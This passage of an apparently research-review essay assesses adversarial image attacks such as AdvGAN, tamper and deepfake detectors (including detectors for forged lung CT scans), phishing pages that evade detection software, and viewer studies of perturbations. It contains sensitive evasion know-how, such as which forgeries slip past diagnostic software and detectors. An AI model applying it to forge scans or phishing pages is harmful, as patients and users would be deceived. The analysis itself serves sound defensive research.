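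The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 100% that Xiao and colleagues reported on similar photographs. The two teams attacked different classifiers, and Mzoughi and colleagues had to enlarge AdvGAN's generator to fit the bigger images but left its settings at their defaults. By their measure, AdvGAN also changed the ImageNet photographs much less than the CIFAR-10 ones (1.28 versus 5.34). A generator tuned for the task might well have scored higher, so the low score is better evidence of how AdvGAN performs at its default settings than of the best it can do.

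The timings from Mzoughi and colleagues also call for caution. They report 60 seconds per ImageNet photograph for AdvGAN, whereas Xie and colleagues altered 10,000 small images in a fraction of a second. Most of the 60 seconds was presumably training, because Mzoughi and colleagues divided the total processing time by only ten images.

Neither of these studies attacked an adversarially trained classifier. Adversarial training has improved since 2018, although even robust classifiers lose accuracy under a strong attack. An attacker who did not know about the defence would probably do worse with AdvGAN today than the 2018 table suggests. How a newer design such as NODE-AdvGAN would do against a current robust classifier is an open question.

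The same idea works outside images. In 2017, Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan used a GAN to alter the features that software uses to recognise malicious programs, so that it would classify those programs as harmless. This attack didn't have to pass human inspection, because people don't judge whether a list of program features looks natural.

### How tamper detectors work

A tamper detector checks a picture mainly for traces of how it was made, rather than for what it shows. For example, tiny flaws in a camera's sensor add the same faint noise pattern to every photograph it takes, so a region without that pattern may have come from somewhere else.

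This method does not carry over easily to medical scans. The 2019 paper on CT-GAN, a system that adds tumours to lung scans or removes them, reports that one such method did not work as supplied on CT-GAN's altered scans. The paper attributes this to the way a CT scanner builds its pictures. The scanner calculates each slice of the body from many X-ray measurements, and the calculation changes the noise.

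Other traces come from the generator, which enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full picture and can leave neighbouring pixels too closely related. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) expose such patterns by shrinking an image to half its size, enlarging it again and subtracting the result from the original. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 104, 100 and 104. Shrinking averages each pair to 102 and enlarging gives four pixels of 102, so the subtraction leaves −2, +2, −2 and +2. This removes most of the picture's content and leaves the fine texture for the detector to examine.

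A detector can also examine an image's frequencies, using a Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averaged these patterns over many CT slices. In real slices, the waves weakened smoothly from broad to fine. Generated slices had streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, and these irregularities differed between generators.

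Most current detectors pass the image, or measurements like these, to a neural network trained on labelled real and fake examples. An early one from 2020 was trained on images from a single GAN, ProGAN, and according to *Fleet* (2026) its developers tested it on 11 kinds of generator. Nobody has to specify which traces matter, but the network may learn traces that only its training generators leave.

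In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten detectors of adversarial examples in work that NIST cites. Researchers have since come to expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against an attacker who knows about it. Most benchmarks for tamper detectors still don't include this kind of test. They typically use images whose makers wanted a good picture or a convincing forgery and did not try to evade the detector.

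### Images from unfamiliar generators

Detectors do well on older generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.93% on a 2023 benchmark that includes three well-known GANs and several early diffusion models.

Ding and colleagues tested 15 ready-made detectors on much newer images. They collected 126,600 images from 26 text-to-image systems released or updated in 2025 and 2026, and matched them with the same number of real ones. Most of the detectors were right about half the time, which a program could achieve on this set by giving every image the same answer. Several detectors came close to doing this. AIDE, for example, recognised 99.3% of the real images and 0.1% of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 49.7%. Eleven of the 15 accepted more than 90% of the real images and caught fewer than 12% of the fakes.

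Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection. AIDE's accuracy rose to 87.1%, and their own detector reached 88.5%. AIDE could evidently find usable traces in the new images once it had examples to learn from. But the retrained detectors had seen all 26 systems, so their scores are little guide to how well they would detect images from a new one. Ding and colleagues also resaved every image as a JPEG to stop detectors from relying on differences in file format, which may have erased some of the fine traces that the ready-made detectors look for.

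At least one detector works well on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called FOX, tested on images from 33 generators, had an average AUC of 96.1% overall and 93.4% on the 14 newest. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

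An AUC can be high even if the detector's usual cut-off between real and fake is badly placed, so this figure is not directly comparable with an accuracy. A badly placed cut-off can't explain the failures in Ding and colleagues' test, because most of the ready-made detectors were also close to chance on a measure that depends only on how a detector ranks the images.

Images that people actually share are harder still to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Each detector did worse on this benchmark than its average across eight others. Some of the images were genuine photographs with a small edit, which leaves most of the picture without traces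 of a generator. In one, someone had removed two parked vehicles so that a fire hazard appeared to be gone.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, catching 51.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 5.6% of the photographs. They used outside knowledge as well as traces in the pixels. For a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames, Kimi-K3's response cited the sign's survival of the wildfire, along with irregular letters and flames. A tamper detector that examines only texture could not use the fact that the sign survived. A forged scan of an unknown patient offers no such clue, because the model has no outside knowledge of what that patient's lungs should look like.

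Hardly any of these newer images came from GANs, and nobody in these tests had trained a generator to mislead the detectors. The benchmarks contained no images from AdvGAN. An AdvGAN image is a real photograph with a faint perturbation added, so a detector trained to recognise fully generated images may not flag it.

### Forged medical scans

*M3Dsynth* (2023) is one of the larger tests of GAN-made forgeries, with 8,577 altered lung scans. The researchers started from 1,018 real CT scans in which doctors had already marked the nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They in-painted a cube 32 millimetres on a side and replaced only the inner 16 millimetres.

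They usually made scans look cancerous by enlarging a small nodule to more than 10 millimetres, and healthy by shrinking a large one to less than 8. Both changes are less conspicuous than adding or deleting a nodule. They made 6,238 scans look worse and 2,339 look better. Two of the three generators were GANs, including CT-GAN's, and these two produced 5,754 of the scans. The third was a diffusion model.

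The forgeries misled diagnostic software. The software generally gave cancerous nodules higher scores than benign ones before the changes, but this pattern reversed afterwards. *M3Dsynth* shows the reversal only in a pair of graphs and gives no success rate. The researchers also gave the software the locations to assess, skipping the stage in which it searches the scan for nodules. The test therefore doesn't show that the software would have found the altered spots unaided.

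They then ran a tamper detector on the same forgeries, again specifying the region to check. Versions trained on ordinary images from two GANs and a diffusion model had accuracies between 44.5% and 52.0%, no better than guessing. Versions retrained on scans from just one of the three medical generators had accuracies between 91.6% and 99.5%, even when the test scans came from one of the other two. On ordinary generated images, the retrained versions were only about 50% accurate. The detector's accuracy depended more on whether it had been trained on the same kind of image than on whether it had been trained on the same generator.

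In a harder test, six detectors had to examine whole scans without being told where the forgery was. The results depended heavily on the cut-off score above which a detector calls a scan forged. With the standard cut-off, a detector called ManTraNet had an accuracy of only 53% to 57%. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of genuine scans, ManTraNet caught 87% to 100% of the forgeries. Another detector, TruFor, had an accuracy of 91% to 96% at the standard cut-off and caught 89% to 100% of the forgeries at the adjusted one. For some detectors, the results still depended on which generator had made the forgeries. Xception, which was trained on the diffusion model's forgeries, caught 96.9% of those but only 37.8% of the ones from a GAN.

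Even a 1% false alarm rate might be too high for a hospital. If it handles 10,000 scans and one is a forgery, the detector would flag about 100 genuine scans along with the forged one. Staff would then have to find another way to tell them apart.

Later studies cover more generators and more kinds of scan. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) assembled images from six kinds of medical imaging and twelve generators, and concluded that forensic methods designed for faces and everyday photographs are poorly suited to medical images. Li and colleagues trained seven detectors on CT slices from one GAN, HA-GAN, and tested them on ten generators. The table shows the accuracy of four of the detectors, including their own, ESF-CTFD. CGAN is another GAN that generates whole slices.

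| Detector | HA-GAN (used in training) | CT-GAN | CGAN | Average over ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 99.75% | 50.00% | 99.88% | 70.42% |
| FerretNet | 100.00% | 76.94% | 67.15% | 78.87% |
| FreqNet | 99.95% | 98.46% | 51.95% | 86.51% |
| ESF-CTFD | 100.00% | 89.83% | 99.20% | 96.01% |

All four detectors are nearly perfect on the generator they trained on, but that doesn't predict how well they will do on the others. FreqNet, which examines frequencies, caught almost every CT-GAN forgery but did little better than chance on CGAN. UFD did the reverse. A hospital would not know which generator a forger had used, so it could not pick the right detector in advance. Ordinary image processing can also hide the traces of forgery. When Li and colleagues blurred about half of the test images, FreqNet's average fell from 86.5% to 75.9%.

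The CT-GAN column has a further weakness. All the genuine slices came from one public collection, CT-RATE, and the CT-GAN forgeries came from a different set of scans. Because CT-GAN leaves most of each scan unchanged, a detector could score well by distinguishing the two sources, without finding the forged tumour. *M3Dsynth* is more convincing on this point because its forgeries and genuine scans came from the same collection, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

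By 2026, forgers could use general image editors instead of a specialised GAN. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten editors that follow written instructions to make 60,000 forgeries from chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Half the forgeries added signs of disease, and the other half removed them. The best existing detector was 91.6% accurate after training on images from all ten editors, but 85.6% accurate when four editors were left out of its training. The paper's own detector fell from 99.2% to 93.9% under the same change.

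These losses are much smaller than those in Li and colleagues' test, probably because the detectors learned from six editors rather than one generator. The test images also included some from those six editors, so the loss on the four unfamiliar editors alone may have been larger.

### Scores without viewers

A benchmark that tests images only against software can give high scores to useless ones. In Mzoughi and colleagues' comparison, SinVAD had a perfect success rate on ImageNet, compared with 32.0% for AdvGAN, but many of its images were invalid and some were black. A classifier that must choose one of 1,000 labels will give a black square some label, and the benchmark counts that as the classifier's mistake. They caught the problem partly through a computed measure of visual similarity, on which SinVAD did very badly. That measure would be less useful for an image that is close to the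 original but has a texture people find odd.

The medical benchmarks also lack human reviewers, so neither can establish joint evasion. *M3Dsynth* tested its forgeries on diagnostic software and tamper detectors, which is more than most studies do, but not on radiologists. In *MedForge*, doctors helped write the guidelines for spotting forgeries, but Chen and colleagues used an AI model to check whether the edits looked anatomically plausible while they refined the instructions that they then used with all ten editors.

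Even a small human study can change the assessment of an attack. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged whether individual images were original or modified. They labelled 91.5% of the unaltered images as original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two attacks that change pixels directly. Neither attack used a GAN. Eight people are too few for precise figures, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

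## Do ordinary viewers notice the changes?

Untrained viewers usually miss a perturbation of a few brightness steps. They notice the larger changes that unrestricted attacks make much more often, at least when they know to look for them. The best-known viewer study of a GAN-based attack used only very small perturbations, so its result is less impressive than it sounds.

### The AdvGAN study

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people notice AdvGAN's changes, using the 100 altered photographs that had misled Inception-v3. They hired 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each pair, a worker saw the original and altered versions for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more "visually realistic" one. Each worker could judge at most 20 pairs. Workers picked the altered image in 49.4% of the 500 choices, compared with about 50%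 expected from guessing.

Every altered image that the workers chose had also misled the classifier, but this is a weak example of fooling both machines and people. The classifier, Inception-v3, had no defence, no tamper detector checked the images, and the workers weren't looking for forgery. Nobody asked the workers what the photographs showed, so the result covers only whether they noticed the changes.

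The test was easy to pass because the perturbation bound was very tight and viewers had two seconds, barely enough time to look at each photograph once, let alone compare their textures.

The question was also a problem because it asked for a preference. Suppose every worker notices that the perturbation makes a photograph slightly sharper. If half of them think the sharper version looks more realistic and half think the opposite, the altered image still gets 50% of the votes. Asking which image had been altered would have been more direct, although someone who sees a difference may still not know which version is the original.

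### Why a missing difference doesn't prove sameness

A result that looks like guessing can also come from a study that is too small. Suppose viewers make only 20 choices and pick the altered image seven times (35%). A split like that could easily happen if they were guessing, so a researcher using a standard significance test would report "no significant difference". But the viewers may really prefer the original about two-thirds of the time, and 20 choices are too few to tell.

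An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the permitted range. At the 5% significance level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the range.

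In this example, the permitted range is 45% to 55%. The rows with 20 and 2,000 choices are invented.

| Number of choices | Share for the altered image | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent to 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 17% to 53% | No | No |
| 500 (Xiao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 45.7% to 53.1% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 47% | 45.2% to 48.8% | Yes | Yes |

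With 2,000 choices, viewers clearly do better than guessing, but by so little that it may not matter.

The AdvGAN result passes this test but would fail with a permitted range of 47% to 53%. The calculation treats the 500 choices as independent, but each worker made about ten of them, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. Xiao and colleagues give a margin of ±1.96 percentage points, whereas the usual 95% margin for 500 independent choices is about ±4.4. I read their study as good evidence that viewers had no strong preference for the originals, and as weaker evidence that they had no preference at all.

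### Small changes in newer studies

Several newer studies asked viewers directly which images had been altered. Their attacks differ from AdvGAN but also make small changes to existing pictures.

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs with versions altered to stop AI image generators from imitating the person. They saw each pair side by side and could pick either image as the altered one or answer that both were the same. With the alterations bounded at 4/255, they picked the altered photograph in 35% of 780 judgements, close to the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. But people who see no difference will mostly answer "both the same", so viewers may have seen the changes in some of the pairs they judged correctly.

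Viewers notice more of the altered images when the bound on the changes is looser. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on AI models that accept both images and text. Viewers, who knew that some of the images had been altered, labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images with a bound of 16/255 and 27.4% with a bound of 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean images with the smaller bound, which suggests that they were guessing more.

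The bound alone doesn't determine what people notice. In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a bound of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images but only about 30% of those from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick 20 images, an attack can have a low percentage simply because the others look worse.

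A similar contrast may have helped the attack in *IAP* (2025), which changes one small patch of a picture. The study's 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most were familiar with adversarial examples. Each compared 20 altered images with the clean originals and could answer that both looked clean. They correctly identified only 4.2% of the new method's images, compared with 94.5% of those from an older patch attack. Seeing ten obvious patches may have led them to expect every altered image to look that bad, but their knowledge of such attacks and the side-by-side originals probably made the new patches easier to spot.

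*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) still used short displays. Participants saw each face for two seconds, then had ten seconds to rate its visible flaws from 1 to 5. The new attack, which changes the lighting, was less noticeable than two older ones. This supports a ranking of the three attacks, but viewers with more time might have found flaws in all of them.

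*AUV-Fusion* (2025) showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and altered product photographs, and treated a score near 0.5 as a sign that users cannot tell the two versions apart. A study of that size could support this claim, but only with an equivalence test whose margin was chosen in advance.

### Reading a generated digit correctly

Song and colleagues had five workers label each digit that a GAN had made from scratch. The workers chose a number from 0 to 9, or "N/A" if the image didn't look like a proper digit, and the majority vote decided the label. On real handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable.

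Song and colleagues generated images to mislead two classifiers with certified defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a known share of images, no perturbation within a given bound can change the classifier's answer. For the stronger classifier, the proof covered 94.2% of test digits with a bound of 0.1, so no attack within that bound could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. The proof doesn't apply to wholly generated images. The team made 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier, keeping only images that the classifier got wrong. Workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other.

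This test shows that the classifier made a mistake people did not make. It does not show that anyone believed the images were real, because a worker could correctly label a digit as a 7 while thinking it looked artificial.

In the separate test that paired generated digits with real ones, workers picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one classifier and 78.2% for the other. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If workers guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the generated digit, they recognised it in about 54% and 56% of pairs.

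The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that a GAN can make an attack less noticeable. Song and colleagues let a conventional attack, which changes pixels directly, make larger changes until it misled the two classifiers about as often as their own attack did. Workers picked out the digits it altered 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, respectively. Because the success rates were similar, the GAN's advantage can't be explained by a weaker attack. But the advantage was only about nine percentage points for the stronger classifier, and small greyscale digits are much easier to imitate than photographs.

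### Six attacks and 346 viewers

Fazlija and colleagues ran a much more careful study of unrestricted attacks on photographs. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked for fluent English speakers who were not colour-blind. Participants had to read five colour-vision test images, study a short explanation of how people edit photographs, and then spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these practice pictures with an ordinary photo editor so that nobody would learn the quirks of a particular attack.

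Each participant then rated 106 images on the five-point scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Fifty were unaltered photographs, 50 came from one of the six attacks, and six were attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two of the six checks was excluded. About 600 people started, and 346 provided usable ratings, 34,600 in total.

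The target classifier was adversarially trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, so the attacks generally had to make larger changes. Viewers saw only altered images that had fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Type | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
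| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues chose their margin of 0.2 by repeatedly drawing random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments. A group's average rating of unaltered photographs differed from that of all participants by up to about 0.2, so a smaller gap could easily reflect who happened to take part. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin.

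A seventh attack, tested on another 50 people, did slightly better, with a gap of 1.01. It searches for the smallest perturbation that misleads a group of other classifiers. But it misled the target classifier on only 3.6% of the photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against software doesn't correlate with how well it escapes notice, but their figures suggest a trade-off. The two attacks that viewers found most convincing had the lowest success rates, and Natural Color Fool had both the highest success rate and the largest gap. Seven attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but one would make sense because a robust classifier forces an attacker to make bigger changes.

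The averages don't rule out that some individual images fooled both the classifier and the viewers. If viewers had rated three-quarters of AdvPP's images −1 and the rest +1, the mean would be −0.5, close to the actual −0.52. In that case, a quarter of the images would have fooled both. An attacker who needs only one image could make many and submit the best.

Viewers in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also gave the unaltered photographs lower ratings and spent about eight seconds on each image, compared with about six in the other experiments. The more convincing alterations apparently made them doubt the real photographs too.

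Computed measures agreed poorly with these ratings. A combined ranking based on eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, although viewers found it the easiest to spot. For SemanticAdv, the correlation between viewers' ratings and SSIM, a measure of image similarity, was only 0.07. Xie and colleagues used SSIM to compare AdvGAN with other attacks. SSIM may work better for faint pixel changes than for recolouring, but viewers would still need to confirm that comparison.

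None of the seven attacks used a GAN, so the study provides no direct evidence about AdvGAN or its successors. Its viewers also knew they were looking for alterations, had just practised finding them, and could earn a place on a leaderboard. Someone who came across an altered picture in ordinary life would probably notice less.

### Phishing pages that got past the software

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or other private data. To succeed, it has to get past detection software and then convince a person that it is the real login page.

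Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether changes that help a page evade software also make people suspicious. Their 470 participants each judged screenshots of pages from 15 well-known brands, knowing that some were phishing. Everyone saw legitimate pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

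| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing pages | 51% |
| Altered with typos | 85% |
| Altered in three other ways | 50% to 56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

A test against software alone would have counted the pages with typos as successes, even though they were much worse at deceiving people. The real evasive pages were also easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages.

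Visually larger changes weren't necessarily more noticeable. The researchers analysed 93 explanations for pages with typos, and 69 mentioned the typos. Of the 89 they analysed for pages with a new background image, only 3 mentioned the background.

Yuan and colleagues describe the other three kinds of alteration as about as effective against people as ordinary phishing. They base this on finding no significant difference, and they did not run an equivalence test. A rough calculation from their results suggests that the most noticeable of the three could have raised the recognition rate by as much as ten percentage points. A modest effect therefore remains possible, though the data rule out one as large as that of the typos.

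People who aren't expecting phishing may be worse at spotting it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) presented their study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, to 126 participants as a survey about website content. Participants saw screenshots of two legitimate pages and 18 real phishing pages that had got past part of a commercial detection system. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five of them about 4.5.

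That average doesn't estimate how often such pages succeed, because most of the hundreds of pages the security company supplied were poorly made and the researchers deliberately chose a mix of good and bad ones. Most participants came from German-speaking countries. Participants may also have agreed that a screenshot showed a brand's page because they recognised the brand, without considering whether the page was genuine. Without ordinary phishing pages for comparison, the study can't show whether evading the software made the pages more or less convincing.

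Familiarity with a brand didn't protect people in either study. Draganovic and colleagues found that participants who knew a brand were somewhat easier to deceive. Yuan and colleagues found that people who visited a brand's website more often made slightly more mistakes, and suggested overconfidence as the reason.

Neither study used a GAN to make its pages. The closest work to the methods described earlier is *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* (2023), which used a trained generator to alter company logos and asked about 250 people how similar the altered logos were to the originals. Yuan and colleagues point out that a logo is only one part of a page, and a detector could still flag the page based on other parts.

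*It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* reports that people can overlook large changes to a logo if it keeps its basic meaning, and supports this with user studies of 150 people. Someone on a phishing page doesn't see the original logo beside the altered one, so the altered logo only has to match what they remember.

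## Do the changes alter what people see?

Small perturbations designed to fool a machine can shift people's judgements in the same direction, but usually by only a few percentage points. Larger ones can make most viewers name a different animal, although it is then debatable whether the picture still shows the original one.

Researchers made most of the images in these experiments without a GAN, usually by changing pixels directly to raise a network's error. The results are still relevant to GAN-based attacks, because a generator like AdvGAN's is trained to make changes that raise the same kind of error within the same kind of bound. If the pattern that makes a network label a dog as a cat also looks slightly cat-like to people, it probably does so whichever method produced it.

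Most of the experiments use a forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the answers offered even if none seems right. If a perturbation changes how often they pick an answer, it has produced a *forced-choice bias*. A *mistaken identification* requires the viewer to believe that the picture shows something it doesn't. Someone who has to say whether a stain on a wall looks more like a rabbit or a teapot may answer "rabbit" without believing that it is one.

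### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns followed each photograph to limit how much more the visual system could process it. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would still see the original animal or vegetable.

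The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They expected images that mislead many networks to be more likely to affect people.

Any noise can cause errors by spoiling a picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down. The flipped version contains the same amount of noise, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. People made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The standardised effect size was 0.66, or about two-thirds of the typical spread in the results. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright perturbation than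 with the flipped one.

Another test left out the correct answer. Participants might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", by up to 40 out of 255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, they chose the targeted label more often than chance. The perturbations therefore influenced which wrong answer people gave, rather than only making the images harder to recognise. But since participants had to give a wrong answer, the test can't show that anyone actually saw a dog.

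The effect may not depend entirely on the brief display. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. However, the researchers acknowledge that the noise may simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments without a time limit, with about 200 people in each except one, which had 400. Several used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These patterns aren't made by altering a photograph, so they have no perturbation size. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise covering about 2% of the pixels, and computer-generated objects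 with misleading textures.

In most of the experiments, participants had to guess what label a machine had given the image. When they chose between the machine's label and a random one for 48 fooling images, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhou and Firestone report that in a harder version, with all 48 labels on the screen at once, 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. When they asked a new group "What is this?" instead of asking for the machine's label, 90% did.

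In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that these last two figures make the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The actual participants matched the machine on only about 10% of the images on average. That is well above the 2% expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the images.

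Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the answer options matter. They asked 200 people to choose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. Half the participants saw the network's label beside three random ones and chose it 49.8% of the time. The other half saw it beside labels that also suited the image and chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", these alternatives included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

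Agreement also depended on the choice of images. It could fall below chance when the researchers swapped in other fooling images that the network labelled just as confidently. It was no better than chance for a set of images they had made themselves, which resembled television static.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to suit the images. This makes disagreement with the network more likely, just as random labels make agreement more likely. Zhou and Firestone had used a less subjective test, with the network's own second choice as the alternative. People still preferred its first choice, but by a smaller margin (about 62% to 38%). But the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" even though "lighter" and "missile" were among its 1,000 possible labels, while people could only narrow the image down to a group of things that are orange and curved.

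Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the objects. They distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it; a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A network that has to pick a label can't express that difference, and neither could their participants. Their experiments therefore show that people can often work out why a machine gave a strange answer, but not that people make the same mistake.

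### A choice between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to detect much fainter influences without hurrying anyone. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph, which stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. The perturbations were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. There were three main experiments, each with about 390 people:

- Both pictures showed, say, a cat. The researchers had perturbed one to look more cat-like to a network and the other to look less so, and asked which looked more like a cat.
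- Neither picture showed a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- Neither picture showed a cat or a truck. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

In all three experiments, people tended to pick the picture the network would have picked. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they did so 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The third experiment is the most convincing because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on the question. If they had just preferred the sharper or less distorted picture, changing the question should have made no difference.

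With the smallest perturbation, participants in that experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time (standardised effect 0.18). A network that the researchers had not used to design the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

A result this close to 50% can still be statistically significant because the study collected so many choices. Each participant made 96 choices, excluding attention checks, or 24 at each perturbation size if the sizes were evenly split. The table compares the number of choices expected at a rate of 52% with the number expected from guessing. The last column gives the standard deviation, which is how much a guesser's total would typically vary by chance.

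| Participants | Choices | Expected from guessing | Expected at 52% | Typical variation from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,248 | 24.5 |
| 389 | 9,336 | 4,668 | 4,855 | 48.3 |

The perturbation adds half a choice per person, too little to distinguish from the normal variation in one person's guesses. Across all 389 people, it adds 187 choices, almost four times the typical variation. Chance would very rarely produce an excess that large. The effect was also statistically significant in the researchers' own test, which allows for differences between participants (p = 0.002).

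Testing more participants makes the estimate more certain but doesn't make the effect bigger. Suppose people follow the perturbation on some trials and guess on the rest. They would reach 52% by following it on only 4% of trials, because their guesses would match it on half of the other 96%. By the same calculation, the network followed the perturbation on about 71% of trials. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull their results towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

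The experiment also didn't ask people what the pictures showed. A participant could choose which of two omelettes looked more like a cat while still recognizing both as omelettes. When the researchers did ask people to classify single images, people made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 out of 255. The perturbations therefore biased people's comparisons but usually didn't change what they thought a picture showed.

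### Larger changes that most viewers follow

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (later retitled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*), found much bigger effects. They designed the perturbations with adversarially trained networks, which they call "robustified", and showed the results to 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, without the masking patterns that Elsayed and colleagues used. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine kinds of animal.

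The researchers limited the overall size of the perturbation, measured as in AdvGAN's size penalty, to 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At that size, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random answers. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

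Perturbations of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same limit had almost none either. The amount of change alone therefore can't explain the result. An adversarially trained network has learned to ignore many of the faint patterns that mislead ordinary networks, so an attack on it has to use changes that also tend to be meaningful to people.

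But the changes are not faint. A size of 30 means a typical change of about 20 out of 255 per image value. This kind of limit also lets an attacker concentrate the changes. If 90% of the values stay the same, the rest can each change by about 62, which could be enough to draw visible parts of another animal. The researchers consider the limit low because random noise of that size barely affects people and two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Both comparisons are fair, but neither shows that the picture still depicts the original animal.

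Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't name the animal in the unaltered photograph. But if a perturbation gives a dog a beak and feathers, someone who answers "bird" may be describing the altered picture quite well. The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can steer what people report seeing, but weaker evidence that those people are mistaken.

### Two experiments with GANs

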